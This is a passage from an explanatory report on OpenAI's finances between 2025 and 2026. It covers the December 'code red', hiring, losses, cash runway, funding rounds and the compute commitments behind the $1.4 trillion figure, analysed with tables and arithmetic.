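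Still, Altman could have delayed advertising because he was worried about money. ChatGPT was on course to bring in nearly $10 billion in 2025, according to Goldman. Losing 5% of that to Google would cost OpenAI $500 million a year, and it might never win those customers back. If advertising would have earned $1 billion in its first year (a figure invented for illustration), an eight-week delay would cost a one-time $150 million or so. On these numbers, OpenAI would come out ahead if the delay saved even 2% of ChatGPT's revenue.

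The danger was greater because Google could afford to lose money on its chatbot for years. Palazzolo reports that Google had generated more than $70 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the previous four quarters. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might give Gemini away, which "could kill the consumer subscription business for OpenAI as well". OpenAI depended on new investment, which investors provided in the hope that ChatGPT would stay ahead.

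Later events support this reply, as lost customers became a financial worry within five months of the memo. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground. According to the Journal, these failures made people inside the company worry about whether it could support its spending on AI infrastructure.

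The code red was therefore partly about money, because Altman was protecting revenue that OpenAI would need later, but there is no sign that he was trying to cut spending that winter. A company worried about its revenue may well want to hire more engineers to improve the product and more salespeople to sell it. OpenAI still announced advertisements in January, before the code red had ended.

### How the alarm ended

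OpenAI released two models within about two weeks of the memo. The first was GPT-5.2, the reasoning model Altman had promised, with which OpenAI regained the lead on many of the main AI performance tests. The Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. A new image generator followed on 16 December to compete with Google's popular Nano Banana.

The code red contributed only a little to GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products as its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red had not directly determined its release date, though she said the extra people and attention had helped.

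OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January with another big release, but kept it going until early March. *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again* (Makwana, 2026), which relied on the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter, reports that it ended after the release of GPT-5.4. Makwana says it lasted nearly four months, though 1 December to early March is only a little over three. Business Today (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT's growth had picked up, and that Altman had told staff in a message that use of Codex had grown by 50%.

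So the code red was still in effect when Altman spoke at the town hall, which makes a link to hiring more plausible than the original timetable would suggest. But it may have affected only part of the company. According to Makwana, Simo said in a podcast that it mainly involved the ChatGPT and product research teams, while long-term research continued as usual. However, *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and that senior staff had left. One of them, the research executive Jerry Tworek, wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

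Simo had reason to play down the disruption, and some of the former employees may have left because of it, so neither account is neutral. Even as the Financial Times described it, OpenAI was moving people and computing power from one kind of work to another. That would change whom it wanted to hire, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer hires overall.

### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

The better evidence for a lasting change comes from March 2026, when Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI had to focus on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", she said. The Journal published the remark on 16 March, and Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* repeated it. According to Quartz, she called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said that Altman and Chen were choosing which work to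 give lower priority. The code red had just ended, but Simo said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red".

She also defended the change publicly, writing on X that companies go through phases of exploring and refocusing, and that when new products such as Codex start to work, "it's very important to double down on them and avoid distractions" (The Decoder, 2026).

This time OpenAI gave up projects. The Information reported that it had already retreated from its plan to sell goods directly inside ChatGPT. In the week of 23 March it shut down the Sora app, and Disney's planned $1 billion investment then collapsed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Disney had agreed in December to bring its characters to OpenAI's products. In the same week of March, OpenAI also indefinitely shelved a planned "adult mode"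 for ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected.

Decisions like these reduce hiring in the Larkspur example, because a company doesn't need new engineers for an app it has closed. If Disney withdrew because of Sora, they also show OpenAI accepting a real loss for the sake of focus. But they came seven or eight weeks after the town hall. Altman may already have been considering such decisions in January, when he said OpenAI would hire more slowly, but he didn't mention them, and in December he had described the side projects only as delayed.

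OpenAI's aim had also changed by March. In December, Altman had moved people towards ChatGPT and its hundreds of millions of ordinary users, but in March Simo wanted OpenAI to "nail productivity", above all for businesses, where Anthropic was ahead. Winning business customers usually takes salespeople and staff who help install the software, so this focus can require a lot of hiring. OpenAI was closing projects that month while planning to nearly double its headcount by the end of the year.

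## The financial explanation: OpenAI's losses and how long its cash would last

As far as anyone has reported, Altman didn't order cost cuts in the code red memo. He could still have slowed hiring to save money, and in January 2026 several critics were arguing that OpenAI was in serious financial trouble.

Proponents of the financial explanation argue that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and depended on investors to keep going. It would soon need to raise more than any private company ever had, partly because it had promised to buy $1.4 trillion of computing. Investors putting in that much money want to know that a company can control its costs. In their view, slower hiring was a visible way to show this and far less painful than layoffs. Even if Altman wasn't desperate for money, he may have thought his talks with investors would go better if OpenAI wasn't about to triple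 its staff again.

### The warnings of January 2026

Thirteen days before the town hall, the New York Times published *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Mallaby (2026) wrote, "My bet is that over the next 18 months, OpenAI runs out of money". He still thought AI companies would make large profits once their models were so personalised to each user that switching to another became painful. Until then, most users could move between several good free models and had little reason to pay.

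Google, Microsoft and Meta could fund AI with profits from their older businesses until it made money, but OpenAI had to raise money from investors. In March 2025 OpenAI had raised $40 billion, more than any company had ever raised in a private funding round or a stock-market listing. Mallaby doubted that investors would supply the much larger sums it needed next. He expected Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company to absorb OpenAI.

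George Noble, who once ran a leading fund at the investment firm Fidelity, was harsher. On 20 January, according to The Week (2026), he wrote on X that OpenAI was "falling apart in real time". *George Noble flags trouble at OpenAI in viral X post* reprints the post, in which Noble said that OpenAI had lost $12 billion in a single quarter and cited a Deutsche Bank estimate that it would spend $143 billion more than it took in before making a profit. Unlike Mallaby, he also thought the technology was reaching diminishing returns. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against companies, agreed with the gloomy forecast and said a collapse would spread to other companies, Fahrutdinov reports.

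Some of Noble's evidence was poor. For example, he listed Greg Brockman among the leaders who had left, but Brockman was OpenAI's president in November 2026, when he spoke to investors about its results. The worry about money was widespread, however. Two days after the town hall, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman asking for assurances that OpenAI would not seek an open-ended federal bailout.

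Neither Mallaby nor Noble wrote about hiring. Tangermann connected OpenAI's losses to its hiring after the town hall, writing that AI companies faced pressure from investors who were "getting antsy" about their returns. He had covered both men's warnings days earlier in *Asset Manager Warns That OpenAI Is Likely Headed for Financial Disaster*, so the unnamed "experts" in his hiring article who gave OpenAI 18 months may be Mallaby alone.

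That link is the weakest part of the case, because OpenAI's investors seem to have had little power over it at the time. In The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026*, one person complains that in fundraising discussions "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI is burning. When Brad Gerstner, one of OpenAI's most loyal investors, asked how the company would pay for its spending commitments, Altman replied, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

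Investors had also known for months that heavy losses were part of the plan. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI shared documents with them that forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028 alone, followed by large profits in 2030 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). Someone who invested after reading that forecast was betting on growth, and a smaller staff would not obviously have reassured them.

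### How Microsoft's accounts revealed a $12 billion loss

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts. Noble's figure of $12 billion came from Microsoft, which owned a large part of OpenAI and used the equity method of accounting. Under this method, a company that owns a quarter of another records a quarter of the other's profit or loss as its own. If the second company loses $100 million, the first records a loss of $25 million, and a reader who knows that figure and the size of the stake can calculate the full loss.

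On 29 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income for July to September by $3.1 billion, compared with $523 million a year earlier. A fuller regulatory filing put the loss at $4.1 billion, which is probably the same loss before tax. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* reports that Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calculated from this figure that OpenAI had lost about $12 billion that quarter.

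The answer depends on the loss figure and ownership stake used. Microsoft owned 32.5% of OpenAI during the quarter, but a restructuring in late October cut its stake to about 27%.

| Loss recorded by Microsoft | Divided by a stake of | OpenAI's implied loss |
|---|---|---|
| $4.1 billion | 32.5% | $12.6 billion |
| $4.1 billion | 27% | $15.2 billion |
| $3.1 billion | 32.5% | $9.5 billion |
| $3.1 billion | 27% | $11.5 billion |

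The first row is the most reliable because it uses the loss before tax and the stake Microsoft held at the time. The last row matches the loss in the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025), but it is close to the first only because its two errors nearly cancel out.

An analyst at the bank UBS suspected that $4.1 billion was too large to be just Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told him that the increase came entirely from those losses. Her answer didn't establish what kind of loss it was, but most of it cannot have been cash.

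OpenAI told shareholders that it had burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025). It burned about $8 billion over the whole year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). That leaves roughly $5.5 billion for the second half, which is less than half of $12.6 billion even if OpenAI burned all of it between July and September.

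A single quarter's loss is also a poor basis for estimating a year's. In his article about Noble, Tangermann wrote that OpenAI was reportedly losing $12 billion "per quarter". That would be $48 billion a year, more than twice its actual operating loss. His later statement that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter is correct whether measured by cash burn, which averaged about $2 billion a quarter in 2025, or by operating loss, which averaged over $5 billion.

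### The accounts that leaked in June 2026

Those operating losses became public five months after the town hall, when the journalist Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. The Financial Times confirmed the figures with people familiar with them. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

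The table shows how OpenAI got from its revenue to its net loss, using figures from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The interest figure is the amount left after accounting for his other figures.

| 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue, such as running the models for customers | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −19.18 |
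| Sales and marketing | −5.73 |
| General and administrative costs | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Change in the value of investors' convertible rights and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | about +2.1 |
| Net loss before other owners' share | −60.35 |
| Part of the loss assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

The largest item, $41.55 billion, comes from the rising value of investors' rights to convert into shares, as in the Larkspur example, and is not a cost of running the business. OpenAI's investors held these rights until the restructuring in October 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times report, says the charge is not expected to recur. The Financial Times put it at roughly $30 billion, perhaps because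 part of the $41.55 billion fell on other owners.

OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion in losses to the other owners of its subsidiaries, as companies do when they share ownership of a subsidiary. Zitron could not tell what the largest of these allocations meant and did not speculate.

The Financial Times also reported a loss of about $8 billion, which leaves out the one-time charge for convertible rights, stock-based compensation, computing that OpenAI obtained with credits from Microsoft, and other items that used no cash. The one-time charge explains only part of the difference between $39 billion and $8 billion, because the operating loss excludes it and is still $20.92 billion. About $13 billion of the difference is ordinary running costs that OpenAI didn't pay in cash. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) wrongly attributes the whole difference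 to the charge.

OpenAI's own forecast supports this. In the documents Smith describes, the company projected spending of about $22 billion and a loss of $9 billion for 2025. Its audited costs were $34 billion, $12 billion more than projected. If OpenAI had overspent by $12 billion in cash, its cash burn would have been far above $8 billion, so the forecast probably left out most of the non-cash costs.

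The $8 billion figure is the most useful for judging whether OpenAI had to slow hiring to survive, because it is closest to the cash that left the company. The operating loss matters to a company preparing to sell shares to the public because it includes pay in shares, which hardly affects how long the cash lasts but leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The net loss of $38.53 billion has little to do with hiring, since OpenAI would have recorded most of it even if it had hired no one all year.

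### How long the cash would have lasted

Reports of how much cash OpenAI had at the end of 2025 seem to conflict. The Decoder reports roughly $40 billion. Zitron writes that OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets, "with almost half of that in cash", or about $25 billion.

Both figures can be correct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), citing company documents seen by The Information, describes the $40 billion as "cash and marketable securities". Marketable securities are investments, such as government bonds, that a company can sell within days. If OpenAI held about $25 billion in cash and $15 billion in securities, the figures would agree and leave $10 billion for its other assets. Nobody has published the exact split, but $40 billion is the better figure for estimating how long OpenAI's money would last, because it could have spent the securities almost as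 easily as the cash.

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder. It raised that forecast to $17 billion by autumn and to $25 billion in early 2026. The table shows when OpenAI would have run out of money with no new investment, assuming it spent evenly through each year.

| Cash burn | 2026 | 2027 | $25 billion lasts until | $40 billion lasts until |
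|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | February 2029 | end of 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 forecast | $17 billion | $35 billion | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Early 2026 forecast | $25 billion | $57 billion | end of 2026 | April 2027 |

Mallaby's 18 months ended in mid-July 2027. With $40 billion, OpenAI would have run out of cash about six weeks later under its autumn forecast, or three months earlier under the newer one. So his estimate was about right if investors stopped putting in money.

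Estimates of how long the cash would last can vary widely with the measure used. *OpenAI, adding it up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), a newsletter article on the leaked accounts, divides the $25 billion of cash by the operating loss and gets about one year. Dividing $40 billion by the $8 billion of cash burn gives five years. The one-year estimate is too short because the operating loss includes non-cash costs and the $25 billion excludes securities, while five years is too long because OpenAI was planning to spend much more.

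But nobody expected OpenAI to go 18 months without raising money. Mallaby was betting that investors would refuse to supply enough. OpenAI could also have chosen to burn less cash. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that it could break even if it wanted to, according to Smith. That is plausible, because OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, The Decoder reports, more than the $25 billion it then expected to burn in total. If it stopped training, its losses would largely disappear, but its models would soon fall behind those of Google and Anthropic.

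When Altman spoke, OpenAI had enough cash for more than a year even on the gloomier forecast, so it had no immediate need to save on salaries. But it would need to raise more money from investors in the following year or so, which gave Altman a reason to appear careful about spending.

### The funding round

Investors agreed to fund OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI first announced a round of $110 billion, which had grown to $122 billion by the time it closed in March 2026. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank led the round, according to capefearadvisors. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment and $852 billion after it. The round was three times as large as the record Altman had set a year earlier, and it is the strongest evidence against Mallaby's claim that investors seemed unlikely to provide what OpenAI needed.

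Much of the money did not arrive immediately, though. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion at the end of December to $73 billion at the end of March, while the company burned $3.7 billion. It must have taken in about $37 billion, less than a third of the $122 billion. Investors were probably due to pay the rest later or once conditions were met, or were providing part of it in a form other than cash.

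Even so, OpenAI was in less danger of running out of cash. If it had kept using cash at its first-quarter rate, $73 billion would have lasted almost five years. Under the early 2026 forecast, the money would have lasted until about November 2027, even if OpenAI received nothing more from the round.

The financial explanation is still consistent with this evidence, since Altman spoke before OpenAI had the money. He may have wanted to show restraint while he was asking for it. The plan to nearly double the staff, reported in March, also fits, since the new money would have removed the reason to slow hiring. But such a plan would normally take more than a few weeks to draw up, so OpenAI may have been working on it while investors were still deciding.

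OpenAI's forecasts fit badly with a show of restraint. Around the time of the funding talks, it raised its forecast of cash burn by $30 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, and by about $111 billion for the years to 2030. It also raised its revenue forecast for the period by about 27%. Altman was asking investors to fund faster growth at a higher cost, and they agreed. Hiring more slowly would have saved very little by comparison.

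People inside OpenAI worried about money that spring, and not only because of its missed targets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* cites an April report by The Information that Friar had voiced concern about how much the company was risking on computing infrastructure. Her reported concern was not about the number of employees.

### Advertising and the stock market

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). At its average rate for 2026, OpenAI would burn through that amount in about eight days, so if it was counting on ads to relieve a shortage of cash, they didn't help much that year.

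Advertising mattered more to OpenAI's long-term promises. The company forecast $2.4 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. At August's rate, advertising brought in only about $83 million a month, so OpenAI was very unlikely to reach even the 2026 forecast.

On 8 June OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which lets the American regulator examine its accounts and plans before the public can read them. Altman said the filing gave OpenAI the option of going public but that the company might still stay private, according to The Energy Mag.

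Preparing for a stock market listing may be the best financial explanation for slower hiring in January, because it could hold even if OpenAI wasn't short of cash. Public shareholders would see the whole operating loss every quarter, including the cost of shares given to staff. The Information reported in April that Altman wanted to list as early as the last quarter of 2026, and a chief executive with that timetable might well start limiting the growth in staff costs nine months ahead. However, no published document or interview shows that Altman linked slower hiring to a listing, and in the spring Friar was telling people inside OpenAI that it might not be ready to list that year.

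### Losses at the end of 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The Financial Times included stock-based compensation and put the operating loss at about $13.5 billion, so this compensation probably accounts for most of the $2.6 billion difference. Landymore calls the $10.9 billion "operating losses" without mentioning that it is adjusted, so a reader who compared it with the Financial Times figure might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's losses had grown by a quarter within weeks.

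On the adjusted measure, OpenAI's loss fell from $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

But OpenAI was using up its cash much faster than planned. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The $45 billion was about 80% more than the $25 billion OpenAI had forecast early in 2026, and more than five times the $8 billion it had forecast early in 2025. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to about $105 billion.

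OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters, which is more than the adjusted operating loss in either the second or third quarter. In 2025, by contrast, cash burn was well under half of the operating loss. The reports don't explain the change, but advance payments for chips and data centres would produce it, as would running out of Microsoft's computing credits.

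These figures make Mallaby's warning look more plausible than it did in March. At the rate OpenAI actually spent, the $40 billion it had at the start of the year would have run out before the year ended. The new funding prevented that, or at least allowed OpenAI to spend so much. With only the $37 billion that had arrived by the end of March, OpenAI would finish 2026 with about $32 billion, enough to last until October 2027 at the forecast rate of spending. If the whole $122 billion had arrived in cash, it would still have about $77 billion at the end of 2027. In either case, its cash would last past Mallaby's deadline of July 2027, unless it again spent more than forecast.

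Investors were also becoming harder to persuade. OpenAI was struggling to close a further funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had cut the round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. It had no credit rating from the major agencies, which made borrowing expensive. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* that OpenAI's stock-market listing had slipped into 2027. Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November.

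In Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, an interview recorded after his first essay, Mallaby again sees a real chance that OpenAI will run out of money "within the next 18 months". A prediction whose deadline moves later is hard to disprove, though by December 2026 investors were closer than in January to refusing to fund OpenAI, as he had predicted. OpenAI was under much less financial pressure when Altman announced slower hiring than at the end of the year. If money limited its hiring, the sharpest slowdown should have come in late 2026.

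## How much OpenAI had promised to spend on data centres, and how firmly

Critics of OpenAI's finances worried more about what the company had promised to spend later than about what it was losing in January 2026. On 6 November 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", according to ITPro. That averages $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

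The phrase "looking at commitments" is loose. It covered signed contracts, staged plans to buy chips and agreements without a published price, and OpenAI would have to pay for very little of this in 2026. A company that owed such sums on fixed dates would have reason to economise on everything else, including staff.

### What made up the $1.4 trillion

Altman gave a total for the planned spending, and outsiders worked out the breakdown from company announcements. In early November 2025, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz added up OpenAI's deals with seven suppliers. Several of these deals are stated in gigawatts of electrical power needed to run the equipment. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

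| Supplier | Amount | What OpenAI would get | Years | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion (estimate) | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI helps design | from late 2026, perhaps to 2032 | 13 October 2025 |
| Oracle | $300 billion | data-centre capacity | $60 billion a year for five years from 2027 | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | cloud computing | not disclosed | October 2025 |
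| Nvidia | $100 billion | chips for at least 10 gigawatts | from late 2026 | by early October 2025 |
| AMD | $90 billion | 6 gigawatts of chips | from late 2026 | 6 October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion | cloud computing | 2025 to 2031 | 3 November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | cloud computing | to 2029 | March, May and September 2025 |

These deals come to $1.15 trillion, which is $250 billion less than Altman's total, and some of the figures are unreliable. The $100 billion listed for Nvidia is what Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI would fill at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's chips, but Tunguz gives no price for the chips.

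OpenAI and Broadcom didn't disclose a price either, so Tunguz assumed $35 billion per gigawatt. AMD's deal works out at $15 billion per gigawatt. At AMD's price, the Broadcom chips would cost $150 billion and the total would fall to $950 billion. If Nvidia's chips cost as much as Tunguz assumed for Broadcom's, the total would rise to exactly $1.4 trillion, though this may be a coincidence.

Some lists also include the same money twice. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* includes both the $300 billion Oracle contract and the $500 billion Stargate project in the $1.4 trillion, but the contract is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank.

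Spending on chips and cloud computing can overlap in the same way. If OpenAI rents a data centre full of Nvidia chips from Oracle, its rent already pays for the chips, and adding Nvidia's sales would count them again. Tunguz expects the Broadcom chips to go partly into OpenAI's own buildings and partly into its partners', so some double counting is likely, but no one can work out how much from the announcements.

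The contracts with the four cloud providers, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, are the firmest part of Altman's total. They came to about $610 billion in November 2025, or 44% of it. A year later, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. By then OpenAI had raised its Amazon deal to $138 billion and signed one with the chipmaker Cerebras. The cloud and Cerebras contracts make up the whole amount, so AIStockWire evidently did not count the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom plans as signed contracts for computing.

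### How the deals work

A $50 million computing deal could be strictly binding on Larkspur, the fictional AI tutor company, or barely binding at all. The table shows what Larkspur would owe if its tutor stopped selling and the company no longer needed the chips.

| Type of deal | What Larkspur would still owe |
|---|---|
| Firm purchase with a minimum spend | the full $50 million, even if it uses nothing |
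| Lease on a data centre | rent until the lease ends, unless it can pass the lease to someone else |
| Payment as each building opens | the price of finished buildings, and nothing yet for the others |
| Contract "up to" $50 million | only what it has ordered or guaranteed |
| Option to buy more | nothing |

Real contracts mix these types. In its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), Amazon promised all the planned capacity by the end of 2026, which is a purchase, with "the ability to expand further into 2027 and beyond", which is an option. CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a maximum, and the company is not guaranteed that much revenue, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese-language news report, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

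Some suppliers also help OpenAI pay for their products. Under Nvidia's planned investment, OpenAI would spend the money it received on Nvidia's products. OpenAI would get chips without using its own cash, while Nvidia would record the same amount in sales and own part of OpenAI. Critics call such arrangements circular. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a customer.

AMD instead gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* explains that OpenAI can use them only as it reaches certain milestones for buying and installing chips. At an assumed price of $200 a share, the full set would be worth $32 billion, more than a third of the $90 billion that AMD hoped to earn. OpenAI would lose part of that value if it bought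 fewer chips, so it has a reason to keep buying even where it isn't obliged to.

### What OpenAI could delay or drop

OpenAI could most easily slow the chip plans, because they come in stages. The first gigawatt of AMD chips was due in the second half of 2026, with five more gigawatts to follow over the life of the agreement. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* reports that, as of September 2026, Broadcom planned to install 1.3 gigawatts of its OpenAI chips in its 2027 financial year. That would leave most of the promised 10 gigawatts for later.

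Outsiders know much less about how easily OpenAI could leave the cloud contracts. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion. OpenAI can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and Cerebras. Anthropic, by contrast, had to describe its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of them as non-cancellable. OpenAI had not published such a filing, so the lack of published terms doesn't mean that it could cancel.

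Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, points out that suppliers deliver computing in batches and that OpenAI incurs the costs of each batch as it comes into use, 杨 reports. If a data centre is built late, the payments are therefore delayed too. In September 2026, most of the 6 gigawatts that OpenAI had ordered from Oracle was still under development.

OpenAI's suppliers also had reason to be flexible if OpenAI ran into trouble. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI equalled almost half of the $638 billion in future revenue Oracle had under contract in 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay on time, Oracle might well prefer a slower schedule to losing its largest customer.

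OpenAI's suppliers had borrowed heavily to build for it. In November 2025, Edwards (2025) cited a Financial Times count of these loans in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*. The $96 billion figure is somewhat too high because $38 billion of it was still under negotiation, but SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave, Blue Owl Capital and Crusoe had already borrowed the other $58 billion. The suppliers, not OpenAI, were responsible for repaying this debt.

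Investors in CoreWeave and Oracle reacted quickly to doubts about OpenAI. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The gap arose because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales made through cloud partners differently, not because OpenAI had lost revenue.

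### How much fell due in 2026

Tunguz estimated that very little of the $1.15 trillion was due in 2026. He spread the spending from the seven deals across years, using the published terms where he could and guessing the rest.

| Year | Estimated spending on the seven deals |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $6 billion |
| 2026 | $14 billion |
| 2027 | $50 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion |
| 2029 | $173 billion |
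| 2030 | $295 billion |
| After 2030 | about $500 billion |

On this estimate, 1.2% of the total was due in 2026. Tunguz warned that his figures could be wrong by 30 to 50%, but even if the 2026 amount were 50% higher, at $21 billion, it would be less than 2% of the total. He expected no payments to Oracle until 2027.

OpenAI's total computing bill for 2026 was much larger than $14 billion, since it forecast $32 billion for training models alone. Either it was paying a lot under arrangements that Tunguz left out, or he guessed too low. The surge in cash burn late in the year suggests some bills came earlier than he expected. But in January 2026 the promises mattered mainly as a reason to raise money for 2027 and later.

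### HSBC's $207 billion gap

In November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC, led by Nicolas Cote-Colisson, assessed whether OpenAI could pay for its commitments. They estimated that it would spend $792 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, and that its total commitments would reach $1.4 trillion by 2033. They concluded that it would need another $207 billion of funding (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*).

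HSBC got this result even though it assumed that ChatGPT would succeed. In its model, 44% of the world's adults use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, and a larger share of them pay. AI companies also win some of the digital advertising market. OpenAI's revenue passes $213 billion in 2030, about 16 times its 2025 level, but the company still isn't profitable.

The gap depends heavily on how many users pay. HSBC calculated that raising the share of paying users from 10% to 20% could add $194 billion of revenue. If the new subscribers used computing that OpenAI was already renting, almost all of that money could go towards closing the gap. But if serving them cost 57 cents per dollar of revenue, the same rate as in 2025, only about $83 billion would be left.

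OpenAI could also sell more advertising, get more out of each chip or raise more money. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily for AI and lenders were getting nervous. OpenAI sold shares instead, and its $122 billion funding round in March 2026 would cover 59% of the gap once investors had paid in full.

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, $192 billion less than HSBC had assumed. It also forecast more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, about $67 billion more than HSBC had. If both figures were right and counted the same things as HSBC's, they would more than close the $207 billion shortfall in HSBC's model. But HSBC had already assumed extraordinary growth when it estimated that shortfall.

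### Gerstner's question and Friar's "backstop"

A few weeks before HSBC published its estimate, Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company "with $13 billion in revenues" could make $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, according to Futurism. Altman's offer to find a buyer for the shares didn't answer the question, but in the same conversation he suggested that OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than the company had projected.

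By October, OpenAI had arranged 20 gigawatts or more of AI computing. Its executives put the full cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, which would bring the total to about $1 trillion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told the Financial Times that month that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments", The Decoder reported.

Altman expected growth to cover the spending. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, also from October, he said, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it." The interviewer suggested that OpenAI's promises to buy computing helped its partners borrow more cheaply. Altman agreed and said OpenAI was working on ways to help them finance construction before the revenue arrived.

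OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused a row at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November when she raised the idea of a government "backstop" for AI financing, meaning a public guarantee that lenders would get their money back. Such a guarantee makes borrowing cheaper but leaves taxpayers with the risk of default. If it cut the interest rate on a $100 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $4 billion a year.

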